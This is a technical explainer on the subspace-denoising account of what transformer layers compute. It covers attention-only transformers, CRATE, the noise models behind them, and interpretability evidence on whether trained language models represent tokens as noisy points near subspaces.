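# Layer-wise subspace denoising as an account of what deep transformers compute

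## What the account claims, and the background it needs

Layer-wise subspace denoising is an account of deep transformers in which each layer removes some of the noise from the data passing through it. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens, each of which changes the vectors a little. According to the account, the vectors start out noisy, the meaningful part of each one lies in some small flat region of the space of all possible vectors, and each layer moves the vectors closer to those regions.

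A series of drawings, one for each layer, illustrates most of the idea. The first has a few straight lines through the middle of the sheet, with dots scattered loosely around each. A dot stands for one piece of the input, and a line for one kind of meaning that a piece can carry. Each new drawing is the same as the last, except that every dot is a little nearer to the line it started beside. After a dozen drawings, the dots lie almost on the lines, and it is easy to see which dot belongs to which line. A real transformer works in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, with flat regions of many dimensions in place of the lines. Nobody marks these regions in advance, so training has to find them.

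*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the simplest version of the idea, a transformer built from subspace denoising alone, without several of the usual parts.

### The parts of a transformer

Transformers process their input as tokens. A token is roughly a word or part of a word in text, and a small patch in an image. The network has a vector for each token at each layer, called the token representation, which changes from layer to layer.

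Each layer computes an update and adds it to the representation it receives. The old vector bypasses the computation through a skip connection (or residual connection). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It consists of the initial vector plus everything that the layers so far have added to it, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because a layer can only add to the stream, it can denoise only by adding something that cancels an unwanted component, or by adding so much to everything else that the component stops mattering.

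A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention is where tokens affect one another. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, compared with the key of another, gives a score for how relevant the other token is, and the value is the material that the head passes along. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that retrieves adjectives, whose keys flag the tokens that happen to be adjectives. In symbols, with $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the query, key and value vectors and $d_h$ for the length of a query, the head computes

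$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{update to token } i \;=\; W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The matrix $W_O$ turns the short result back into a full-length vector. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the highest score gets most of the weight. In a language model the sum runs only over the current token and earlier ones.

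The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In another example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, once a head has brought "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", a feed-forward layer can combine the two into a representation of the bridge itself. These layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so a proposal to do without them is drastic.

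Layer normalisation brings vectors to a standard scale before the next computation. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant that skips the subtraction. Either way, normalisation mostly removes the vector's overall length and keeps its direction, so the next computation is affected by the proportion of noise in a representation and hardly at all by the absolute amount.

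### Subspaces, projections and what counts as noise

The lines in the drawing are subspaces. A subspace is a flat set of vectors that includes the origin, such as a line or plane through the origin in ordinary space. In a transformer, the relevant subspaces might have 64 or 128 dimensions, the typical size of the space in which a single attention head works. A $p$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space can be described by a $d \times p$ matrix $U_k$ whose columns are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. These columns are called an orthonormal basis, and the index $k$ identifies the subspace.

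The projection of a vector $z$ onto the subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to $z$. Multiplication by $U_k U_k^\top$ produces it, and so splits any representation into two perpendicular parts:

$$z \;=\; \underbrace{U_k U_k^\top z}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{(I - U_k U_k^\top)\, z}_{\text{noise}} .$$

Suppose a line on paper has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a dot sits at (5, 2.5). The dot's projection onto the line is (4.4, 3.3), which has length 5.5, and the remainder is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The signal is therefore 5.5 times the size of the noise. A layer could raise that ratio to 11 by either shrinking the remainder to 0.5 or stretching the projection to 11. Doing both would raise it to 22. All three cases count as "closer to the line" in the drawing, because only a dot's direction from the middle of the sheet matters.

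Under this split, everything outside a token's own subspace counts as noise, even if a later layer needs it. Elhage and colleagues instead describe the residual stream as a memory in which layers store information for one another in different subspaces, and where information stays until some layer deletes it. They found hints that certain heads and feed-forward neurons do the deleting. But on their view, a component outside one subspace may well carry information in another, and a layer that suppressed it would do damage. Measurements are needed to determine whether "noise" is the right word for these components in a real model.

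### From sparse coding to the attention-only transformer

The method behind the account predates the transformer and comes from sparse coding, the problem of rebuilding an input, such as a patch of a photograph, as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. The standard way to find those patterns was ISTA (iterative shrinkage and thresholding). Each round of ISTA multiplies by a matrix, then shrinks every pattern's coefficient and sets the smallest to zero, and the rounds repeat until the answer stops changing. This was too slow for real-time use. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) fixed the number of rounds, treated each round as a layer of a neural network, and trained the matrices and thresholds to get as close as possible to the answer ISTA would eventually reach.

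Researchers now call this unrolling. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) defines it as turning each iteration of an algorithm into one layer, so that a pass through the network amounts to running the algorithm for a finite number of steps. This is appealing because each layer has a purpose by design, which the layers of an ordinary network lack. But a trained network can keep the form of an algorithm and lose some of its properties. Gregor and LeCun noted that, with learned matrices, the network is not guaranteed to reach the true optimum if someone runs it for more steps than it was trained for.

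Unrolling needs an algorithm, and an algorithm of this sort needs an objective, a quantity that each step improves. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) introduced one called rate reduction, which is higher when the representations as a whole spread out while each group among them stays compact. It is calculated from the coding rate, an estimate of the bits needed to store a set of vectors. In *ReduNet*, Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021) then unrolled the steps that increase rate reduction into a network. They wanted to ask what a deep network ought to do with its data before asking why existing ones succeed. ReduNet's parameters are computed directly from the data, layer by layer, without back-propagation, the usual training procedure that adjusts all parameters at once to reduce errors at the output. ReduNet resembled convolutional image networks more than transformers,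 and it was not competitive on large real-world tasks.

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to transformers with a network called CRATE, derived by adding to the objective a preference for representations with few nonzero entries. Each CRATE layer takes two steps. The first compresses the tokens toward a set of subspaces and resembles attention. The second makes the tokens sparse and replaces the feed-forward layer. This second step is one iteration of ISTA, so CRATE still uses the 2010 idea. Unlike ReduNet, CRATE learns its subspaces by ordinary back-propagation, with a separate set for each layer. Yu and colleagues also connected the attention-like step to denoising through diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps.

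Wang and colleagues built the attention-only transformer by keeping the compressing step and the skip connection and dropping the sparsifying step. Layer normalisation is optional. Several of the same people then collected the programme's work in a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, whose second version (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026. Yi Ma, of the University of Hong Kong and Berkeley, is a co-author of the book and of the work on ReduNet, CRATE and the attention-only transformer. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, from August 2026, continues this research by assigning one part of the objective to the training loss and building the layers from the rest.

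### Three claims that need different evidence

This literature mixes statements about networks that its researchers designed with statements about transformers in general, so it helps to distinguish three claims.

The design claim is that a network made of subspace-denoising layers can be trained to work well. We can test it by building such a network, training it, and comparing it with an ordinary transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Gregor and LeCun's warning is a reason to also check whether the layers still denoise once training has set their matrices. If the network passes, the design claim is true, but we can't conclude anything from this about GPT-2 or other models that weren't built this way.

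The descriptive claim is that ordinary trained transformers denoise their token representations toward subspaces, layer by layer. Yu and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that transformers "can be naturally viewed as" carrying out such a scheme. Buchanan and colleagues go further in the book, where they hope to have persuaded the reader that popular deep networks serve to carry out optimisation procedures of this kind, which lower the coding rate of the representations. However, the layer-by-layer measurements they present before that statement come from CRATE, which was designed to behave this way. CRATE's attention step is a special case of ordinary attention in which the query, key and value matrices are equal, so an ordinary transformer could denoise in the same way, but whether training leads it to do so is an empirical question.

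Testing this account on an ordinary model requires locating candidate subspaces in it and tracking signal and noise through its layers. The test can mislead if the subspaces are fitted to the last layer's representations. That layer is bound to fit best, so finding that tokens approach the subspaces with depth shows very little. Random subspaces and an untrained copy of the model would be sensible controls. If each layer may have its own subspaces, as in CRATE, "closer to its subspace" has no fixed meaning until the tester specifies which layer's subspaces to use.

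The explanatory claim is that this denoising is the main reason transformers work. Wang and colleagues state it most strongly in their conclusion, where they say their findings suggest that "subspace denoising via attention heads is the core mechanism underlying transformer ...". They add that feed-forward layers contribute only marginally. Their lay summary on the conference page makes the slightly weaker claim that denoising is "a core reason transformers work well". Both versions depend on the descriptive claim being true, since denoising cannot explain why ordinary transformers succeed if it does not occur in them.

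The account also needs causal evidence. The cleanest evidence would come from an intervention on an ordinary model that blocks the denoising, leaves the rest of the computation intact, and ruins performance. A good score for an attention-only network is much weaker support, because the network still has attention heads, whose fundamental job, according to Elhage and colleagues, is to move information from one token to another. Such a network might predict text well because of that movement, with the denoising as a by-product. An experiment would have to vary one while holding the other fixed to separate their effects.

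## Modelling token representations as noisy points near subspaces

The account has to start from a model of the data that specifies which part of each representation is noise. Wang and colleagues define such a model formally and offer it as an idealised approximation to the representations inside trained language models. Their theorem about denoising holds only for data that follow this model.

### Signal in one subspace, noise in the others

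Take $N$ tokens and $K$ subspaces with orthonormal bases $U_1, \dots, U_K$, where subspace $k$ has $p_k$ dimensions. Divide the tokens into $K$ groups, one per subspace, so that every token belongs to exactly one group. Definition 1 gives a token $i$ in group $k$ the representation

$$z_i \;=\; \underbrace{U_k a_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq k} U_j e_{i,j}}_{\text{noise}} .$$

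The $p_k$ entries of $a_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and they determine the token's position within its own subspace. The entries of $e_{i,j}$ are drawn the same way but with variance $\delta^2$, and they determine how far the token deviates into subspace $j$.

If the subspaces are two perpendicular lines on a sheet of paper, a dot that belongs to the horizontal line has a horizontal coordinate of typical size 1 and a vertical coordinate of typical size $\delta$. For a dot that belongs to the vertical line, these sizes are swapped. Horizontal displacement is therefore signal for dots that belong to the horizontal line and noise for dots that belong to the vertical line.

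Wang and colleagues measure the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for a whole group at once. They stack the group's representations as the columns of a matrix $Z_k$ and compute

$$\mathrm{SNR}(Z_k) \;=\; \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^\top Z_k \rVert_F}{\lVert (I - U_k U_k^\top) Z_k \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The starting value is easy to work out if the subspaces are perpendicular to one another and all have $p$ dimensions. A token's signal has $p$ entries of variance one, so its squared length averages $p$. Its noise has $(K-1)p$ entries of variance $\delta^2$, so its squared length averages $(K-1)p\,\delta^2$. The $p$ cancels:

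$$\mathrm{SNR} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{(K-1)\,p\,\delta^2}} \;=\; \frac{1}{\delta\sqrt{K-1}} .$$

With five subspaces and $\delta = 0.2$, the SNR is 2.5. Raising $\delta$ to 0.5, the noisier of the two levels that Wang and colleagues simulated, lowers it to 1, where noise and signal are equally large. Adding subspaces also lowers the SNR, since noise can lie in each added subspace. At $\delta = 0.2$, the SNR reaches 1 with 26 subspaces.

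### CRATE's version, with noise in every direction

Yu and colleagues used a different noise model for CRATE, in which a noisy token is $x = z + \sigma w$. Here $z$ lies exactly in one of the subspaces, $w$ has an independent standard normal entry for every dimension of the space, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The noise falls partly inside the token's own subspace and partly in directions that belong to no subspace.

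The difference can be large. Suppose a 1,024-dimensional space contains five perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions each, and the noise level is 0.2. Under Definition 1, the noise occupies the 256 dimensions of the other four subspaces, and the SNR is 2.5. Under CRATE's model, with a signal of the same strength, the noise outside the token's subspace occupies 960 dimensions, and the ratio of signal to noise falls to about 1.3.

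Under Definition 1, projecting a token onto its own subspace recovers the signal perfectly. Under CRATE's model, noise inside the subspace survives the projection and leaves an error about a fifth as large as the signal, which the SNR formula above would count as signal. Definition 1 therefore favours methods that work by projection more than CRATE's model does.

The two papers also use their models for different purposes. Yu and colleagues use a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians mainly as a target for how a network's final representations should be distributed. They add noise to it, in a simplified setting with a single token, to show where attention-like operations might come from. Wang and colleagues present their mixture as a description of what trained language models already contain, so unlike the target, it needs support from measurements of GPT-2.

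### Perpendicular subspaces and round clouds

Wang and colleagues assume that the subspaces are perpendicular and call this "not restrictive", because random low-dimensional subspaces of a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. This argument is less convincing for their own models. The smallest attention-only language model they trained is 1,024 dimensions wide and has 16 heads. If each head's subspace has 64 dimensions, 16 perpendicular subspaces fill the entire space.

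Random subspaces aren't bound by that limit, but they overlap. A vector in one random 64-dimensional subspace keeps about a quarter of its length when projected onto another ($\sqrt{64/1024} = 0.25$). That overlap is small for a single pair, but over fifteen other subspaces the squared lengths of the projections add up to about 15/16 of the vector's squared length. A noiseless token's projections onto the other subspaces would therefore have nearly as much total squared length as its projection onto its own. Wang and colleagues say that a slightly more sophisticated analysis extends their results to subspaces that aren't perpendicular, but they don't give that analysis.

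The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. It makes each group a round cloud centred on the origin, with no preferred direction inside the subspace and no clumps. If a subspace encoded the days of the week, one would expect seven clumps, but Definition 1 would model them as a single round cloud.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) gives a criterion that shows how little structure this is. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is a weekday". Under the criterion, a feature is multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A Gaussian cloud always splits into independent parts, so a 64-dimensional subspace under Definition 1 holds 64 separate one-dimensional features, linked only by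 the group label.

In Definition 1, each token's signal is also independent of every other token's. Yu and colleagues note that real tokens aren't independent, and that their joint distribution, including which words occur together, is part of what a network should learn.

### Tokens that carry several features at once

The assumption of one subspace per token is the most problematic, because it conflicts with two widely held hypotheses that Wang and colleagues cite in support of their model.

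The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature as a direction in the representation space. A token that has the feature has a component along that direction, and a longer component means more of the feature. As Engels and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis has historically also included the claim that a representation is a sum of a few such components. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can hold far more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works because few features are active on any one token, so the interference between them stays small. In symbols,

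$$x \;=\; \sum_i f_i\, v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, the number of features is much larger than the dimension of $x$, and most of the $f_i$ are zero. Engels and colleagues generalise this by letting each feature have several dimensions, so that a matrix $V_i$ takes the place of the vector $v_i$ and $f_i$ becomes a short vector.

Both the superposition sum and Definition 1 add up terms from several directions or subspaces, but every nonzero term in the superposition sum is content, whereas Definition 1 counts one term as content and the rest as noise. In "She moved to Paris in May", for example, the token "Paris" is a city, is French, is where someone moved to, and comes early in the sentence. Suppose these four features are equally strong and lie in four perpendicular subspaces. Whichever subspace we choose as the token's own, its SNR is $1/\sqrt{3}$,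 or about 0.58, and a layer that raised this ratio would be suppressing three features relative to the fourth. That fits badly with a remark by Yu and colleagues, in their longer paper on CRATE, that a general-purpose representation needs to encode almost all the essential information about the data.

Sparse sums of features do lie on a union of subspaces if each combination of features defines its own subspace. Wang and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they summarise earlier studies as finding that representations lie on a union of possibly many low-dimensional subspaces. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and many of them overlap heavily. Choosing four of sixteen subspaces gives 1,820 combinations. If the original subspaces have 64 dimensions, each combination has 256, and two combinations that differ in only one feature share 192 of them. Treating each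 combination as a subspace therefore keeps the assumption that each representation lies near a single subspace, but gives up the assumption that the subspaces are roughly perpendicular.

A better repair would let each token have its own small set of subspaces and count only what lies outside all of them as noise. The SNR would then need a new definition, and the current theorem wouldn't cover it.

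### Evidence for subspaces in trained models

Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and scored each result by how hard it was to split into parts that are independent or that don't occur together. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. In each case the points lay in order around a circle.

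They then checked whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the same task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that token's representation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, so finding a structure in a model doesn't show that the model can use it.

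These results are good evidence that some small subspaces matter to a model's computation, but weaker evidence for Definition 1. The weekdays cluster at the corners of a heptagon, which is far from a Gaussian cloud, and the circle is only one of many terms in the token's representation. Engels and colleagues also found few other features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

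Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tried to divide the whole space into subspaces. They start from features that exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other word, so a model can pack all the possible previous tokens into one subspace without much confusion. Features that often occur together would interfere if they shared a subspace, so the model has a reason to place them in perpendicular ones. A subspace then works like a variable in a computer program, which holds one value at a time.

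Neighbor distance minimization rotates the representation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. If a block holds a single variable, the tokens' projections onto it should bunch together, so the method trains the rotation to bring each projection close to its nearest neighbour. It merges blocks that still share too much information. In the four tested layers of GPT-2 Small, it produced 11 to 13 blocks per layer.

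To test whether the blocks mean anything, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier research had located in GPT-2 Small. One comes from sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. They ran the model on the same sentence with 1701 in place of 1732, then inserted the contents of one block from that run into the original run. For one 64-dimensional block, this lowered the total probability of valid answers by about 0.30. None of the other twelve blocks lowered it by more than 0.054.

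Across all five tests, they scored how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks, from 0 for an even spread to near 1 for a single block. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks made by clustering sparse-autoencoder directions, adapting a method from Engels and colleagues, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

The random rotation is an important control because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, showed that randomness can produce results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on the geometry of concepts. Here, the random rotation clearly doesn't produce similar results. A more serious worry is that Huang and Hahn picked the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. But the settings scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and all but two beat 0.56, so the choice of settings probably explains only a little of the advantage.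 The method forces the blocks to be perpendicular, so their being perpendicular is not a discovery about GPT-2.

They found a similar separation in two larger models, using prompts that claim Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A model can repeat that claim or answer "Physics" from memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one 256-dimensional block affected only recall from memory, while a 64-dimensional block affected only copying from the prompt. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. Nobody has mapped the mechanisms in these models in the same detail, so there is less to check the blocks against.

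In one of their examples from GPT-2, the representation of the word "a" at a single layer held the current token in one block, the previous token ("under") in another, the position in the text (around 118) in a third, and the topic (licences and permission) in a fourth. Under Definition 1, only one of these could count as the signal.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on synthetic data whose structure was known in advance. Five independent hidden processes generated each sequence, and their outputs at each step were merged into a single token, so the data did not reveal the separate parts. Tracking each process separately would take 10 dimensions, while tracking every joint combination would take 242. The main model had four layers and a width of 120. Before training, its representations needed about 100 dimensions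 to account for 95% of their variance, and after training they needed 11.

The five subspaces were nearly perpendicular. Their separate dimensions added up to 14, but together they took up 12. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost useful information, the models still used about 10 dimensions early in training. With enough noise, they later used more.

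This is the cleanest evidence that training alone can produce nearly perpendicular subspaces. But the data was built from separable parts, and it's only a conjecture that large language models learn such subspaces from text. As in Huang and Hahn's picture, the subspaces represent variables, since every token carries information about all five processes. Definition 1 instead treats subspaces as categories, with each token belonging to one. Evidence for subspaces as variables supports the general idea that representations divide into low-dimensional parts, but it counts against the model Wang and colleagues analyse.

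### Curves and irregular points

Some representations lie in a small subspace but use only a thin part of it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the representations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a single twisting curve within those dimensions.

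The model uses the six-dimensional subspace to predict line breaks. Removing it had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break, and changing the count within it was enough to change where the model broke the line. This is the kind of subspace the account needs. Gurnee and colleagues could also predict the count from the representation with a linear formula, at an $R^2$ of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect), even though the representations of the counts don't lie along a straight line, so a good linear fit is poor evidence that a representation is straight.

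The curve also makes it harder to define noise. A point can lie in the six-dimensional subspace but far from the curve, where it corresponds to no particular count, or it can lie on the curve in slightly the wrong place. The researchers used classifiers to read off the count, with a typical error of about 5 characters, and took this error as a sign of noise in the representation itself. Projecting onto the subspace would remove neither kind of error, and Definition 1 has no term for them.

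*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) poses a more general challenge. It tests whether the vectors that a model assigns to its vocabulary, before any layer has acted on them, lie on a manifold, which is a smooth shape, possibly curved, with the same number of dimensions everywhere. For each token, the researchers counted how many others lie within a given distance and measured how this count grows with distance. The count grows with the square of the distance on a plane, with the cube in three dimensions, and so on. If the rate changes abruptly at some distance, the token's surroundings are either irregular or very sharply curved.

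They found such changes at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. This is only about one token in a thousand, but failing to detect an irregularity doesn't show that a token's surroundings are smooth. The estimated number of dimensions also varied widely between tokens. At short distances in GPT-2, it was 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

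This damages the subspace picture less than the title suggests. A union of subspaces would also fail the manifold hypothesis, just as two crossing lines aren't a manifold because of the point where they meet. Subspaces of different dimensions could also explain some of the variation in dimension, although Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes equal dimensions. GPT-2's median estimated dimension fell from 389 at short distances to 14 at longer ones, roughly as expected from noise around a lower-dimensional structure. The irregular tokens are harder to explain, since perpendicular subspaces meet only at the origin.

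Robinson and colleagues' test comes close to where the theorem's assumption must hold. Wang and colleagues motivate Definition 1 with studies such as that of Engels and colleagues, who examined interior layers of trained models. But the theorem applies the definition to the representations entering the first layer, which a language model builds from these vocabulary vectors.

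## How one attention step can move a token toward its subspace

Suppose a network already has the right subspaces and noise level, and it receives one noisy token. There is a standard statistical method for estimating the clean token, and Yu and colleagues worked out the estimate for a mixture of subspaces. The resulting formula contains a softmax and closely resembles attention, but its softmax assigns weights to subspaces, while the softmax in attention assigns weights to tokens. Whether attention denoises depends largely on whether weighting tokens can have the same effect as weighting subspaces.

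### The best estimate of a clean token

The derivation uses CRATE's noise model, $x = z + \sigma w$, where the clean token $z$ lies in one of $K$ subspaces. The posterior mean, $\mathbb{E}[z \mid x]$, is the estimate of $z$ with the smallest average squared error. It averages all clean tokens that could have produced $x$, weighting each by its probability given $x$.

Tweedie's formula expresses the posterior mean through the density $q$ of the noisy tokens:

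$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \;=\; x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log q(x) .$$

The gradient $\nabla \log q(x)$, called the score, points in the direction in which $\log q$ rises fastest. The best estimate therefore moves the token toward regions where noisy tokens are more common, and the factor $\sigma^2$ makes the move larger when there is more noise.

The proof starts from the density $q(x)$, which is an average, over all clean tokens $z$, of a normal density centred on $z$. Differentiating each normal density with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the averaged result by $q(x)$ weights each clean token by its probability given $x$, so $\nabla \log q(x) = (\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] - x)/\sigma^2$. Rearranging gives the formula.

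With a single subspace and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the noisy coordinate in a direction outside the subspace has variance 0.5. The gradient is $-x/0.5$, so the correction is $-x$ and the coordinate becomes zero. In a direction where the signal has variance one, the noisy coordinate has variance 1.5, so the correction is $-x/3$ and two thirds of the coordinate remains. The step therefore removes the token's component outside the subspace and shrinks the component inside it.

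With several subspaces, the estimate also has to allow for uncertainty about which one the token came from. Each subspace has its own gradient, and the gradient for the mixture is their average, weighted by the probability that the token came from each. Under some assumptions, Yu and colleagues simplify the result to

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, U_k U_k^\top x, \qquad w_k = \operatorname{softmax}_k\left(\frac{\lVert U_k^\top x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

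The attention step projects the token onto every subspace and adds up the projections, giving the longest one the most weight. Less noise makes the weights more uneven.

Suppose the subspaces are the two axes of a sheet of paper, the token is at (2, 0.5) and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. Then $2\sigma^2 = 1$, and the scores are just the squared lengths of the projections, 4 and 0.25. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.977 and 0.023, and the output is

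$$0.977 \times (2, 0) + 0.023 \times (0, 0.5) \;\approx\; (1.95,\ 0.01).$$

The horizontal part was 4 times the size of the vertical part and is now about 170 times its size. A token at (1, 1) would get equal weights and end up at (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter but no closer in direction to either axis.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The simplified formula requires the noise to be small compared with the signal in every direction of a subspace. The worked example meets this condition only if the signal's variance is much larger than 0.5. If the variance is one, the correct weights are 0.92 and 0.08, and the exact posterior mean is about (1.23, 0.03). The formula still gives the right axis the larger weight, but that weight is too large, and the formula doesn't shrink the token enough.

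The formula also assumes that $\pi_k \det(\Sigma_k + \sigma^2 I)^{-1/2}$ is the same for every subspace, where $\pi_k$ is the share of tokens from subspace $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of their signal. This holds if all subspaces are equally common and have the same dimension and variances. If tokens from the vertical axis were nine times as common as those from the horizontal axis, the horizontal weight in the example would fall from 0.977 to about 0.83. Higher-dimensional subspaces also capture more of any vector, including pure noise, so a fair comparison would penalise them, but the formula has no term for this.

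Yu and colleagues present the formula as an approximation, though they think a rigorous version for vanishing noise would take little extra work. As the noise vanishes, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest subspace, and the step becomes an ordinary projection onto it.

### Building multi-head subspace self-attention

Real tokens aren't independent, so Yu and colleagues wanted an operator that denoises them together. They separately derived multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA), which has one head per subspace, as an approximate gradient step on a compression objective.

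Head $k$ multiplies every token by $U_k^\top$, which gives the token's coordinates within subspace $k$. These coordinates serve as query, key and value alike, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their coordinates. $U_k$ then turns the weighted average back into a full-length vector. Adding up the heads gives

$$\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)_i \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k \sum_{j} a^{(k)}_{ij}\, U_k^\top z_j, \qquad a^{(k)}_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left( (U_k^\top z_i) \cdot (U_k^\top z_j) \right).$$

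In the derivation, the new token is a blend, $(1-c)\,z_i + c\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)_i$. The CRATE network instead adds the MSSA output to the old token through the skip connection, and Wang and colleagues do the same with a step size $\eta$. The sum $z_i + \eta\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)_i$ is $1+\eta$ times the blend with $c = \eta/(1+\eta)$, so it has the same direction, and the extra length makes little difference after layer normalisation.

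Wang and colleagues show that ordinary attention becomes MSSA under the settings

$$W_k^Q = W_k^K = W_k^V = U_k, \qquad W^O = [\,U_1, \dots, U_K\,],$$

apart from the usual scaling of the scores. A head then has one matrix in place of four. An ordinary head can always imitate an MSSA head, but an MSSA head can't imitate most ordinary ones. Its scores are symmetric, so before the softmax, token $i$ scores token $j$ exactly as $j$ scores $i$. A head that retrieves adjectives for nouns would have trouble with this, because it needs nouns to score adjectives highly whether or not the two resemble each other. A token's score with itself is also its squared length within the subspace, and no token of equal or shorter length there can score higher. MSSA heads therefore favour the token itself and close copies of it.

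Yu and colleagues say their derivation mathematically confirms Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that equal query, key and value matrices would be more sensible. That seems too strong. The derivation produces equal matrices because it starts with a single basis per subspace, so it can't show that separate matrices would be worse. Wang and colleagues expect that the more flexible form may be better at denoising the complicated representations in large models.

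### Comparing subspaces and comparing tokens

In the ideal step, each token has one set of weights that sums to one over the subspaces, so raising the weight of one subspace lowers the others. In MSSA, each token has a separate set of weights in every head, and each set sums to one over the tokens, so raising a weight in one head does not lower the weights in another.

Both papers describe the weights in MSSA as a distribution of membership. At most, the weights indicate which tokens belong together within subspace $k$, and they never compare subspaces for a given token. Even within a subspace, they are unreliable. The tokens (2, 0) and (−2, 0) lie on the same line, but their dot product in the horizontal head is −4. A token on the other line, at (0, 2), gets a score of 0 and so receives more weight. The ideal step uses the squared length of the projection, so a token's side of the origin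 doesn't affect it.

The clearest test is a set with only one token. Softmax over a single score is always 1, so MSSA reduces to

$$\mathrm{MSSA}(z) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top z .$$

If the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space, these projections add up to $z$ itself. MSSA then returns the token (2, 0.5) unchanged, and the skip connection doubles it to (4, 1), which points in the same direction. The ideal step would have removed nearly all of the token's vertical part.

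If the subspaces don't fill the space, MSSA removes whatever lies outside all of them. In the earlier example of five subspaces in 1,024 dimensions, this raises the SNR under CRATE's noise model from about 1.3 to 2.5. The SNR can't go higher because the remaining noise lies in the other four subspaces. Under Definition 1, all the noise lies in the other subspaces from the start, so one-token MSSA removes none of it.

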